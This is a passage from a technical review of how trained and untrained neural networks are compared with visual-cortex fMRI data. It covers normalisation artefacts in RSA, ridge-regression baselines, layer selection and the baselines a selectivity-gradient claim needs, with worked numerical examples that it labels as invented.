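The untrained network scored 0.053 at V1 and the trained one 0.022, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.043 for the difference. An earlier version of the paper, which averaged the three people's brain data before the comparison, gave 0.076 and 0.034. Networks trained with three alternative learning rules, designed to be more biologically plausible than standard training, also scored below the untrained network. In LOC the trained network scored higher, with 0.008 against −0.003 for the untrained one. Leutenegger concluded that architecture mattered more than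 the learning rule for early visual areas.

All these scores are low, partly because the brain data are noisy. When Leutenegger compared each person's V1 dissimilarities with the average of the other two people's, the mean correlation was only 0.051. This is a lower bound on the noise ceiling, and the untrained network reached it. A model that described each photograph only by its average luminance also reached it, scoring 0.054, so matching V1 at this level doesn't require edge detectors or even a network.

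### Changing the size of the images

The network had learned from images 32 pixels wide, but the comparison with the brain used images 224 pixels wide. *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (Leutenegger, 2026) repeated the comparison at six image sizes without retraining the networks. At 32 pixels, the untrained network scored 0.045 and the trained one 0.046, so the untrained network no longer had an advantage. At 224 pixels, the untrained score had risen to 0.053 and the trained score had fallen to 0.023.

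A mismatch between the training and test sizes does not seem to explain the gap, because two larger networks trained on 224-pixel images, ResNet-50 and the transformer Swin-Tiny, also matched V1 better at low resolution. Missing batch-normalisation averages did not explain it either. The untrained network still led by 0.022 to 0.027 at 224 pixels when Leutenegger gave it averages gathered from images of the test size.

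Larger images also contain finer detail. To separate detail from size, Leutenegger shrank every photograph to 32 pixels and enlarged it again. The gap at 224 pixels was then 0.035, slightly larger than the 0.030 with full detail, and most of it had already appeared at 64 pixels. The extra detail was therefore not necessary to produce the gap. Leutenegger left the cause open, but it may have to do with the size of the filters relative to the image. A three-pixel-wide filter covers 9% of the width of a 32-pixel image but only 1.3% of a 224-pixel one.

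Luminance accounted for part of the effect. Removing its contribution from both the network's and the brain's dissimilarities halved the untrained network's score, from 0.053 to 0.026, and reduced its lead from 0.030 to 0.017.

### Does training degrade the match to V1?

*Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, May 2026) tracked how training changes a network's match to V1. Under standard training, the V1 score fell from 0.102 to 0.011 after one pass through the training images. Two learning rules that use only local information seemed to preserve more of the match. The score fell from 0.093 to 0.070 under predictive coding, in which each layer learns to predict the one below, and from 0.097 to 0.067 under a rule based on the timing of simulated nerve impulses.

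The current version keeps this text but adds two corrections. In August, Leutenegger reported a programming error that affected only the two local rules. During the comparison with the brain, batch normalisation in the networks trained with these rules rescaled each batch of test images by its own averages, which hid the changes caused by training. With the error fixed, training lowered the V1 score by 0.040 under predictive coding, 0.031 under the standard method and 0.018 under the timing rule, so predictive coding no longer preserved the similarity to V1.

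Even the repaired result for predictive coding may have little to do with learning. Training changed the network's first-layer weights by only about 2%, so Leutenegger suspects that the drop came from the accumulated normalisation averages.

The August correction still stated that training worsens the match to V1 under every rule. In a later note, Leutenegger adds that this result also depends on the analysis. If each model unit is standardised first, the trained network's match to V1 is 0.011 higher than the untrained network's at the end of training. Leutenegger has not repeated the new analysis for earlier stages. The paper also reported a small rise in the match to LOC, from −0.001 to 0.011, without a significance test.

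### Choosing the best layer

The drop from 0.102 to 0.011 also depends on how the May paper chose layers. At each stage of training, it reported whichever layer matched V1 best. When Conv1 is used at every stage, the score falls from 0.053 to 0.012 after the first pass and then recovers to 0.023.

The April paper shows how much the choice of similarity measure can matter. The table gives the best layer for each area. FC1 is the first fully connected layer.

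| Area | Untrained: best layer | Score | Trained: best layer | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V1 | FC1 | 0.102 | Conv1 | 0.022 |
| V2 | FC1 | 0.061 | Conv1 | 0.012 |
| LOC | Conv1 | −0.002 | FC1 | 0.012 |
| IT | FC1 | 0.004 | FC1 | 0.009 |

Choosing the best layer for each area increases the untrained network's lead over the trained network at V1 from 0.031 to 0.080. It also makes the trained network's layers match the visual areas in the expected order, while the untrained network's order seems to be nearly the reverse. But the untrained network's best layer for LOC scored −0.002, compared with −0.003 for the layer originally assigned to that area. Both scores are close to zero, so that entry in the table is meaningless.

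FC1's high score at V1 is probably not due to chance. The interval around the Conv1 score implies a standard error of about 0.008. If four layers were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would be only about 0.008 too high on average. FC1 scores 0.049 above Conv1. Leutenegger suggests that FC1 compresses the image into 512 units in a way that happens to correlate with the fMRI signal. Whatever the reason, it would be wrong to infer that V1 resembles a late stage of processing.

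### Twenty-eight ways to compare the same networks

In November 2026, Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, varied three choices that every such RSA involves:

- The model units can stay as they are, or the researcher can subtract each unit's mean over the images, divide by its standard deviation, or do both.
- The distance between two patterns can be correlation distance, cosine distance (which skips the subtraction of each pattern's own average) or Euclidean distance (the straight-line distance).
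- The voxels can keep the dataset's own normalisation, or the researcher can also centre or standardise them over the images in the analysis.

These choices give 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations. Subtracting a constant from a unit or voxel does not change Euclidean distances, so the 12 Euclidean combinations contain only four different analyses. Adding the other 24 gives 28 different analyses.

Leutenegger applied all 28 to THINGS and to the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), which has fMRI recordings of eight people. The NSD analysis used 515 photographs that all eight had seen three times. In the table, an analysis counts as favouring one network only if the 95% interval for the difference at V1 excludes zero.

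| Brain data | Untrained ahead | Trained ahead | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| THINGS | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| NSD, standard normalisation | 0 | 13 | 15 |
| NSD, not normalised | 1 | 10 | 17 |

The five analyses in the first row are the original one from April and the four Euclidean ones. If the April paper had standardised the model units, it would have reported a lead of 0.011 for the trained network instead of 0.030 for the untrained one. Standardising the units also reduced the effect of image size. From 32 to 224 pixels, the difference between the networks changed by 0.002 with standardised units, compared with 0.031 without.

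The analyses of a dataset are not independent, because they all use the same images and people. The counts still show that the result at V1 was fragile. The result at LOC was less fragile, since the trained network scored higher in all 36 combinations in THINGS, though the interval excluded zero in only 20.

### Ridge regression favours the trained network

Leutenegger also fitted encoding models by ridge regression, following a plan written before the main analysis. The regression predicted each V1 voxel's response from the Conv1 channels, averaged within the cells of a grid over the image. A 1 by 1 grid gives one average per channel, as in the RSA, while an 8 by 8 grid gives 64 and keeps much more information about where things are. The score is the median correlation between predicted and measured responses across reliable voxels.

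| Pooling grid | Untrained minus trained, THINGS | Untrained minus trained, NSD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 by 1 | −0.021 | −0.017 |
| 2 by 2 | −0.035 | not tested |
| 4 by 4 | −0.043 | −0.054 |
| 8 by 8 | −0.045 | −0.070 |

The trained network scored higher than the untrained one at every grid, in all five training runs in THINGS and in all eight people in NSD. Going from the 1 by 1 to the 4 by 4 grid raised the trained network's THINGS score from 0.064 to 0.086, while the untrained network's score stayed at 0.043. Averaging over the whole image, as the RSA did, therefore missed part of what training had added.

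However, pooling does not explain why the two methods disagree, because the trained network scored higher under ridge regression even at the 1 by 1 grid. The choice of voxels does not explain it either, because in one THINGS participant the untrained network scored 0.028 higher than the trained network under RSA and 0.029 lower under ridge regression on the same voxels.

### A response profile common to all trials

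The disagreement came mainly from the voxels' average responses. Some voxels respond more strongly than others whatever the image, so all the response patterns can share a profile. Researchers usually remove this profile by standardising each voxel, but the result depends on which trials they include.

Each person's THINGS recordings took 12 sessions, and Leutenegger originally standardised each voxel over all 9,840 trials. But the 720 photographs in the analysis all came from a single session. A voxel's average in that session could differ from its average over the whole experiment, so part of the common profile remained. When Leutenegger subtracted the session averages, the untrained network's lead shrank from 0.030 to 0.005. When only the differences between runs within the session were removed, the lead was 0.035.

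The next table shows the untrained score minus the trained score at V1 for three ways of treating the voxels. The 100 test images are a separate part of THINGS, and their presentations were spread over all 12 sessions. Every row uses responses to single presentations so that the rows are comparable.

| Images | Not normalised | Standardised over all trials | Standardised within each session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
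| THINGS, 720 images | +0.100 | +0.030 | +0.005 |
| THINGS, 100 test images | +0.078 | 0.000 | −0.007 |
| NSD, 515 images | +0.116 | −0.012 | −0.012 |

Standardising over all trials works for the test images and for NSD because their presentations are spread over many sessions, but it fails for the 720 images from one session. Without any normalisation, the untrained network leads in all three rows.

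The NSD result is the strongest evidence for this explanation. Before downloading the unnormalised data, Leutenegger recorded a prediction that the advantage would appear in them, and it did in all eight people. The advantage also depends on the model units keeping their own averages, because standardising the units changed the difference from +0.116 to −0.004.

### How subtracting the mean can reverse the distances

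A small example shows why a common profile matters so much to correlation distance. Suppose four units respond to images A, B and C as follows:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image A | 21 | 23 | 1 | 3 |
| Image B | 15 | 17 | 7 | 9 |
| Image C | 18 | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Mean of the unit | 18 | 18 | 6 | 6 |

Units 1 and 2 respond strongly to every image and units 3 and 4 weakly, which is the common profile. Subtracting each unit's mean leaves (3, 5, −5, −3) for A, (−3, −1, 1, 3) for B and (0, −4, 4, 0) for C. The correlation distances change completely:

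| Pair | Distance before | Distance after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 0.01 | 1.76 |
| A and C | 0.15 | 1.86 |
| B and C | 0.24 | 0.68 |

The subtraction turns B and C from the least similar pair into the most similar, because both are below average in unit 2 and above average in unit 3.

The distances before the subtraction depend mainly on how closely each image follows the common profile. The correlations of A, B and C with the mean pattern are 0.995, 0.970 and 0.894. If we call these values $g$, we can predict the order of the distances from the sum

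$$A_{ij} = 2 - g_i - g_j$$

which is 0.03 for A and B, 0.11 for A and C, and 0.14 for B and C. Two images look alike if both follow the profile closely, even if their individual deviations from it have little in common.

By contrast, the subtraction does not change the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between A and B, which stays at 12 because the same mean is removed from both patterns. Ridge regression is also unaffected, because it fits a constant for each voxel and its score measures only how the voxel's response varies from image to image.

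### Why the common profile favoured the untrained network

Leutenegger uses "response amplitude" to mean how close an image's pattern is to the common profile. In V1, this amplitude followed contrast energy (a measure of how strongly an image drives a set of edge filters) more closely than it followed luminance. In the unnormalised NSD data, the untrained network's amplitudes matched the brain's about as well as the trained network's did, with correlations of 0.189 and 0.187 respectively.

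The difference arose because amplitude influenced the untrained network's dissimilarities more than the trained network's. In NSD, the rank correlation between the dissimilarities and the sum formula above was 0.56 for the untrained network and 0.21 for the trained one. For the brain's dissimilarities, it was 0.88 in the unnormalised data and 0.07 after normalisation within sessions. With the profile left in, RSA therefore compared a brain ordering based largely on amplitude with a similar ordering from the untrained network.

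Multiplying these correlations roughly estimates the similarity that amplitude alone would produce. The estimate is 0.88 × 0.189 × 0.56, or 0.09, for the untrained network and 0.88 × 0.187 × 0.21, or 0.03, for the trained one. The difference of 0.06 has the same sign as the measured difference of 0.116 but is about half as large, so this calculation leaves something out.

A direct test supports the explanation more strongly. Leutenegger removed the part of the brain and network dissimilarities that the amplitudes could predict, then compared what remained. In NSD, the untrained network went from leading by 0.116 to trailing by 0.009. In the unnormalised THINGS data, its lead fell from 0.100 to 0.021, so amplitude explains most but not all of the advantage there.

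The same mechanism might explain why the untrained FC1 layer matched V1 so well. Cho and Saul's formula implies that dense random layers with rectified units give all images a shared positive average response, so amplitude may influence FC1 even more than Conv1. Leutenegger's reanalysis did not cover FC1.

### Two simple image features beat every network

The trained network's lead under ridge regression does not mean that it describes V1 well. Leutenegger ran the same regression on just two maps of each photograph, one of luminance and one of local contrast, averaged over the same grids. This baseline scored higher at V1 than every network at every grid, in both datasets. With the 4 by 4 grid, the scores were:

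| Features | Number of features | THINGS | NSD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luminance and contrast | 32 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Trained network | 512 | 0.086 | 0.395 |
| Untrained network | 512 | 0.043 | 0.342 |

The baseline had one-sixteenth as many features, so its lead cannot come from having more regression weights. It scored below both networks in the object-selective region of NSD, so its success was specific to V1.

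Adding the trained network's features to the baseline in THINGS lowered the score from 0.106 to 0.090. This doesn't prove that the network contributes nothing beyond luminance and contrast, because the regression applied the same penalty to both sets of features. Leutenegger also tried separate penalties. The combined model still did worse than the baseline in some cases, which failed the check for that analysis, so he did not interpret the results.

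Both networks also leave much of the NSD data unexplained under RSA. When Leutenegger averaged the three presentations of each image, the lower bound of the noise ceiling was 0.516, compared with 0.051 in THINGS. The untrained network scored 0.051, or 10% of the NSD bound, and the trained network scored 0.068, or 13%.

### Predictions that failed

Leutenegger recorded predictions before each step of the November reanalysis, and 24 of the 88 that he could evaluate failed. Some of the failures ruled out plausible explanations:

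- In the first NSD participant, the untrained network was ahead by 0.013 under Euclidean distance, which suggested that it captured the overall strength of responses better. In the other seven people it was behind by 0.011 on average and ahead in only one.
- Luminance and contrast should have explained most of the advantage in the 720 THINGS images, but removing both reduced it only from 0.030 to 0.016.
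- An earlier step had pointed to differences between scanner runs as the source. Removing them should have reduced the advantage to 0.015 or less, but it rose slightly to 0.035.
- The untrained network should have matched the brain's amplitudes better in all three THINGS participants and at least six of the eight in NSD. It did so in only one and five.

With Euclidean distance, the untrained network leads in THINGS by 0.023 (interval 0.004 to 0.041), regardless of how the voxels are normalised. This lead remains unexplained. A common profile cannot be the cause, because it does not affect Euclidean distance. NSD showed no such lead, so the lead may be specific to the THINGS images or to the three people who saw them.

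### How much weight the reanalysis can bear

All four papers are preprints by a single author, Leutenegger, who had to correct the earlier ones several times. For the November paper, he used the language model Claude to write analysis code and most of the text, and checked the results with reproduction tests. He did not publicly register the written plan for the ridge regression, and he already knew some of the THINGS results when he ran the main analysis. He also chose the thresholds for the later predictions after seeing earlier results.

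THINGS has only three participants. One had ridge scores near zero, and the other two saw the images in the same order. NSD has eight participants and much more reliable responses. The main network is small and was trained on only 8,000 images, but six standard architectures trained on ImageNet gave the same result in NSD. With the original RSA method and normalisation within sessions, each trained version's average score at V1 was 0.005 to 0.057 higher than its untrained counterpart's.

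There is therefore good evidence that normalisation produced most of the advantage reported in April, but weaker evidence about how often the same problem affects other studies. The problem cannot explain the high scores Kazemian and colleagues found for untrained networks, because they fitted regressions. It could affect comparisons based on RSA, such as the one in which Cichy and colleagues found a better match to V1 without training, but only if a common profile remained in both the brain data and the model units.

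## What baseline a gradient claim should meet

A selectivity gradient is evidence of learning only if training makes it steeper. The architecture, the test images and the analysis can each produce a gradient without learning, and no single control rules out all three. A convincing claim therefore needs several baselines, each tested with the same images and analysis as the trained network.

### Comparing slopes

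The simplest measure of a gradient is the slope of a straight line fitted to the selectivity of successive layers. If $s(l)$ is the selectivity of layer *l* and $\bar l$ is the average layer number, the slope is

$$b = \frac{\sum_l (l-\bar l)\,s(l)}{\sum_l (l-\bar l)^2}$$

The quantity to test is the trained slope minus the untrained slope. Here is an invented example with five layers:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Slope |
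| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.105 |
| Untrained | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.036 |
| Difference | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.069 |

Training steepened this gradient by 0.069 per layer. For a series of images from scrambled to intact, $s(l)$ can be the d-prime between responses to the two ends of the series. The d-prime should be signed, so that a shift from preferring scrambled images to preferring intact ones counts as a rise.

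A significant slope in the trained network but not in the untrained one is not enough to show that training steepened the slope. Suppose the trained slope is 0.05 and the untrained slope is 0.03, each with a standard error of 0.02. Only the trained slope differs significantly from zero, but the difference between the two is 0.02 with a standard error of 0.028, which could easily be chance. For the same reason, the significant rises that Truzzi and Cusack found only in trained networks do not by themselves show that training made the rises steeper.

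A fitted straight line can also hide the shape of the change. In Baek and colleagues' untrained networks, the share of face units rose sharply between two layers and then hardly changed, so researchers should plot the values for every layer as well as reporting the slope.

The difference between slopes varies with the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training images, and with the choice of test images. Suppose its standard deviation in the invented example is 0.020 between pairs of networks and 0.025 between sets of test images. With ten pairs and one set of images, the standard error is √(0.020²/10 + 0.025²), or 0.026, so the difference plausibly lies between 0.02 and 0.12. A researcher who considered only the seeds would get a standard error of 0.006 and a range of 0.06 to 0.08. Training more networks does not reduce the uncertainty from the images.

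*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compares language models with brain recordings. Its statistics across seeds apply only to new training runs of the same design. Covering new participants and stimuli would have required scores for each participant and stimulus, which the scoring software did not provide.

### Which explanation each baseline excludes

| Baseline | Rival explanation |
| --- | --- |
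| Low-level image measures | The stimuli differ in something simple, such as contrast |
| Several untrained networks | The architecture produces the gradient, or one random draw was unusual |
| Permuted or norm-matched weights | The sizes of the learned weights are enough, whatever their arrangement |
| Normalisation set on real images | Training changed the scale of the signals |
| Training on shuffled labels | Any training on these images produces the gradient |

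Researchers can calculate low-level measures (brightness, contrast and edge strength) directly from the images and treat each measure as a unit. To test a gradient, they should take the measures over windows as wide as each layer's receptive field. If contrast separates faces from chairs better over larger windows, it produces a gradient without a network.

Such a baseline can be hard to beat. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) compared six networks trained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) with a baseline that used only the strength of the signal in five frequency bands. A simple classifier using these band strengths recognised emotions better than one using any of the six frozen networks, and no network beat the baseline at detecting imagined movements. Five of the six beat it at identifying sleep stages, but for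 three of those five, an untrained copy of the network scored higher than the trained one.

**Several untrained networks.** A single untrained network is only one draw. When Jeon and colleagues initialised the same architectures twice, the two scores differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes how to turn a set of random networks into a formal test. (The title refers to a demonstration in which an uncorrected fMRI analysis found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon.) Applied to slopes, with *B* untrained networks, the p-value is

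$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of untrained slopes at least as steep as the trained slope}}{B+1}$$

With 19 untrained networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, and a p-value below 0.01 requires at least 100 untrained networks. The test uses only one trained network, so it does not measure how much trained networks vary, which can be a lot. Jeon and colleagues also trained all the weights of each network on the task itself. On one data set, a pretrained network called LaBraM scored 0.060 lower than its randomly initialised copy with one seed, but 0.059 higher on average over five seeds.

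The best design saves each network's starting weights and compares the network with itself before and after training. A two-sided sign test needs at least six such pairs to reach p < 0.05. If training steepens the slope in every pair, the p-value is 0.0625 with five pairs and 0.031 with six.

**Permuted or norm-matched weights.** If a gradient disappears when researchers shuffle the learned weights, as the sparseness gradient did in Liu and colleagues' experiments, the distribution of the weights alone cannot explain it. Norm-matching preserves less than shuffling does, because it keeps only the overall size of each unit's weights, or of blocks of them, and draws their direction at random.

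**Normalisation set on real images.** Batch normalisation subtracts a stored mean from each channel and divides by a stored standard deviation, which are 0 and 1 in a newly initialised network. Suppose, in another invented example, that a channel's responses have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and average 5.5 to faces and 4.5 to objects. Few responses are negative, so rectification barely changes these averages, and the face-selectivity index (their difference divided by their sum) is 0.10. If the stored values instead match the channel's actual mean and standard deviation, the averages become 0.25 and −0.25 before rectification. Rectification then sets about half of the responses to zero, and the index rises to about 0.3 without any change to the weights.

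Researchers can remove this difference by running real images through the untrained network to set its stored values without changing its weights. They should use the same kind of images for the trained network, and keep the values fixed during the test so they do not depend on which images share a batch.

**Training on shuffled labels.** If a network trained on randomly assigned labels has as steep a gradient as the normally trained network, the gradient still comes from training, but not from learning the categories. The gradient claim of Cichy and colleagues passed this kind of test, since their random-label network showed no ordering in time. Researchers should also report how well the network fitted the shuffled labels, since a failure to fit them may explain the lack of a gradient.

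Shuffling the labels of a classifier fitted on top of a network tests whether the classifier's inputs contain information about the labels. Jeon and colleagues refitted their band-strength classifier on shuffled emotion labels 500 times for each way of splitting the data. Scores averaged about 0.12 with shuffled labels, while the correct labels gave 0.17 to 0.22. This shows that the recordings contain some information about emotion, but it does not test what any network learned.

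### Choosing layers and units on separate data

Jeon and colleagues also measured the effect of picking the best layer after seeing the test results. They fitted a simple classifier to the activity at several stages of each frozen network. They did this for six models, each in a trained and an untrained version, on three data sets, for 36 combinations in all. They then picked the best stage once by its test score and once by its score on separate validation data.

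Picking the stage by test score instead of validation score raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of the 36 combinations, an intermediate stage seemed to beat the output when picked on the test data but scored clearly below it when picked on the validation data. In one network, an intermediate stage's apparent advantage of 0.006 became a disadvantage of 0.139.

Part of this drop may come from poor choices on the validation data, because a small validation set can miss a stage that really is good. The two largest changes both occurred on an Alzheimer's disease data set with only four people in its test set. Picking the stage with the highest test score overstates its advantage, because that score is partly luck. The true advantage of the best stage therefore probably lies between the two estimates. A slope avoids having to choose a stage because it uses every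 layer.

Choosing the layer properly did not remove every peak. In the group's own network, an early stage scored 0.202 higher than the output at distinguishing two kinds of imagined movement. But the untrained copy had the same peak, 0.183 above its output. This difference of 0.019 is smaller than the average difference between two random draws of weights for the same architecture, so there is no good evidence that training contributed to the peak.

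The design of the network's first stage may explain the result. A programming error made all 64 filters in that stage pass mainly signals below 1 hertz instead of the intended 2 to 100 hertz, and the untrained copy had the same error. Jeon and colleagues describe the study as exploratory because they added validation-based selection after seeing their first results.

Selecting the highest-scoring units can create a gradient where none exists. Suppose no unit in AlexNet prefers faces, and a researcher measures d-prime with 200 images per class, which gives a standard error of 0.10. If the units were independent, the 100 highest-scoring units would average about 0.37 in Conv1 and 0.31 in Conv5, because Conv1 has more units to choose from, and the researcher would report that selectivity falls with depth. On new images, both averages would be about zero, so researchers should measure selectivity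 on images they did not use to select the units.

The researcher should also select units separately in the trained and untrained networks, using the same rule. Measuring untrained units at the positions of the most selective trained units would make the untrained network look less selective than it is.

### Why the percentage "due to architecture" depends on the scale

The share of the gradient we attribute to architecture depends on how we scale selectivity. In the invented example, the untrained slope is 0.036 and the trained slope is 0.105, so dividing the first by the second gives a share of 34%. If we take the logarithm of each selectivity value first, the slopes are 0.253 and 0.407, and the share is 62%.

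Both calculations are correct. The ordinary slope measures how many points selectivity gains per layer, while the logarithmic slope measures the factor by which it grows. Selectivity grows by about 29% per layer in the untrained network and 50% in the trained one. If the values are difference-over-sum indices, we can also convert them into response ratios. An index of 0.52 means the response to the preferred class is 3.17 times the response to the others. These ratios rise by 0.101 per layer in the untrained network and 0.473 in the trained one, so the untrained slope is 21% of the trained slope.

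| Scale | Untrained slope | Trained slope | Share "due to architecture" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response ratio | 0.101 | 0.473 | 21% |
| Selectivity index | 0.036 | 0.105 | 34% |
| Logarithm of the index | 0.253 | 0.407 | 62% |

The data do not favour any of these scales, so no single percentage describes the contribution of architecture.

This can affect how researchers describe a result. In *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy*, Fatan Serj, Parraga and Otazu (2026) trained a network without labels, using rules that adjust each weight from activity within the network instead of an error signal passed back from its output. A linear classifier on its features was 80.1% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 61.4% before learning, averaged over 14 seeds. Learning added 18.7 points, which is 27% of the trained network's performance above the 10% chance level,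 but it removed 48% of the untrained network's errors. The abstract credits learning with "the majority of the gain", although the paper later gives the 27% figure.

Whether training steepens or flattens a gradient can depend on the scale. If selectivity rises from 0.05 to 0.10 across the layers of an untrained network and from 0.30 to 0.40 in a trained one, the absolute increase is twice as large in the trained network. But selectivity doubles in the untrained network and grows by only a third in the trained one, so the trained network's gradient is flatter on a logarithmic scale.

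A change of scale is less likely to reverse the comparison in the main example, because the two networks start at almost the same level. The untrained network rises from 0.08 to 0.22 and the trained network from 0.10 to 0.52. Both cover the range from 0.10 to 0.22, so the untrained network would show the larger rise only on a scale that treated the step from 0.08 to 0.10 as bigger than the one from 0.22 to 0.52. Researchers can check their own results in this way, and should choose the main scale before they see the data.

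### When architecture and learning interact

Dividing a gradient into shares also assumes that architecture and learning make separate contributions. Fatan Serj and colleagues tested a similar assumption by removing parts of their network, including a learning rule that makes units respond less alike and a memory module that stores and retrieves patterns. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the last value calculated from the reported loss.

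| | With memory | Without memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With the rule | 80.1% | 76.9% |
| Without the rule | 74.6% | 73.1% |

The memory and the rule together add 7.0 points, but each one's share depends on which we add first. If we add the memory first, it contributes 1.5 points and the rule 5.5. If we add the rule first, it contributes 3.8 and the memory 3.2. The researchers call these comparisons exploratory. Removing the memory also removes about 115,000 weights, so the memory's size may matter as well as its function.

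Architecture and learning are even harder to separate, because a network can have an architecture without learning but cannot learn without an architecture. We can only ask how a specific component changes the effect of training. If *b* is the slope, with subscripts for trained (T) or untrained (U) and for whether the component is present (1) or absent (0), the interaction is

$$I = (b_{T1}-b_{U1}) - (b_{T0}-b_{U0})$$

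A positive value means that training steepens the gradient more when the component is present. Farzmahdi and colleagues' result suggests such an interaction for mirror-symmetric tuning, because pooling had a strong effect only when training had made the earlier layers suitable for it. Like the percentages, the interaction depends on the scale.

We can interpret the trained-minus-untrained slope as the effect of training on one particular architecture without assuming that the contributions of training and architecture are additive. That effect may be larger or smaller in another architecture.

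### A sixfold gap in a game-learning study

Even a very large difference between trained and untrained networks may not concern a gradient. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used language models to predict the brain activity of people learning new video games. The models received text descriptions of what each player saw, and the researchers fitted the models' internal activity to fMRI recordings of 21 people. The regression also included key presses, the game and level, and elapsed time, so that the models would not be credited with brain activity that these variables explained.

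For three models with 9, 27 and 35 billion parameters, the trained version scored 6.4 to 6.9 times as high as a random-weight version of the same architecture. Both scores use each person's best layer out of the same seven. Picking the best layer inflates both scores, but it probably inflates the random one proportionally more because that score is closer to zero, so the selection is unlikely to have created the gap.

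Botos and colleagues included this control because untrained networks had nearly matched trained ones in earlier work with video games. Shuffling the model's activity in time, a control used in such studies, also lowers the score. But shuffling destroys the link between the model and the game, so the lower score can show that the link matters, but not that the model had to learn anything.

The size of the gap again depends on the scale. The scores are correlations, and when they are converted to explained variance, the trained models explain roughly 41 to 48 times as much as the untrained ones. On either scale, architecture alone cannot account for the trained models' performance.

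The gap in scores between trained and untrained models does not show whether training also affects which layers best match which regions. In the trained models, visual regions matched early to middle layers best, while frontal and parietal regions matched later ones. The researchers show this pattern only for trained models. If an untrained model scored one-sixth as high in every layer and region, it would have the same pattern, so the random versions need the same layer-by-region analysis.

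### Random directions with the learned weight sizes

In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) used norm-matched weights to test whether training makes units specialise. In their main experiment, they trained networks with 4,096 hidden units on artificial data with 60 inputs and 25 clusters. Each cluster had one input that identified it and another that determined the value the network had to predict. The last ten inputs were irrelevant.

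Let $m_c$ be the component of a unit's weights along the direction that identifies cluster *c*, and $p_c$ the component along the direction that matters for prediction in that cluster. The unit's specialisation score is

$$S = \max_c \sqrt{\frac{m_c^2 + p_c^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

where $w_i$ are the unit's individual weights. The score is 1 if all of a unit's weight lies along the two directions of a single cluster. A unit counted as specialised if it scored at least 0.9.

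Training might concentrate weight on the useful inputs without favouring any one cluster. To rule this out, Abedsoltan and colleagues kept the total size of each unit's weights on the 25 identifying inputs and on the 25 predictive inputs, but randomly redrew the direction of the weights within each group 5,000 times for each trained network. In rectified networks, 15.7% of the active units were specialised after training, compared with none in the randomised versions. At a threshold of 0.7, the figures were 32.4% and 0.017%.

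This baseline rules out weight size as an explanation, but it is easy to beat. A score of 0.9 requires 81% of the squared weight to lie on two inputs. Even if all of a unit's weight were in one group of 25, a random direction would reach that score for some cluster only about once in 100 million draws. A unit can also pass by identifying a cluster and doing nothing else. Swapping the predictive weights between units would be a stricter test of whether training pairs the two directions, because it would break only the pairing and preserve the alignment within each group.

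The networks have a single hidden layer, so the experiment does not test a gradient. Applying the same control to each layer of a deeper network could show whether specialisation rises faster than expected from the weight sizes. Researchers would need to define the relevant directions for each layer, which is simple for artificial data but difficult for photographs.

### Is an untrained network too weak or too arbitrary?

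Beating random weights can be hard enough to be a meaningful test. In the EEG results, untrained networks matched or beat trained ones for three of six models at identifying sleep stages, and for three of six at recognising emotions. In V1, Farahat and Vinck found almost no difference between a trained network and a random one. An untrained network is hard to beat when the architecture or the stimuli account for most of the result, which is also when results from trained networks alone are most misleading.

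The objection is stronger when the trained network easily outperforms the untrained one, because the comparison does not show what in the training mattered. In that case, a network trained on different material is a better control. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* mainly compares language models trained on stories with models trained on computer code, using the same training procedure and evaluation. It also includes random-weight models, but only as "a matched reference, not a permutation null", to show whether training adds anything beyond the architecture, the way the text is split into units and the fitted regression.

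The objection that the control is arbitrary concerns the choice of random weights. Schoenholz and colleagues showed that a poor choice of scale can erase differences between stimuli before they reach the later layers. Almost any trained network would look good compared with such a control. A network's own starting weights are not arbitrary, because they are the state that training changed. If a published model's starting weights are no longer available, researchers can use the original initialisation method and repeat the test with several weight scales. If the trained slope is steeper than the untrained one at every scale tested, the choice of scale does not affect the conclusion.

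The choice between fresh, permuted and norm-matched weights matters because each tests a different explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends random networks that keep the architecture but disrupt the computation under study. Fresh weights meet this recommendation when the claim is that training created the gradient, and permuted weights meet it when the claim is that the arrangement of the learned weights matters.

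An untrained network is a more questionable control for claims about development in the brain. These experiments don't show that a newborn animal's cortex resembles a network with random weights, and evolution may have given the cortex structure that such a network lacks. So a gradient that appears in a network only after training could be present in an animal at birth.
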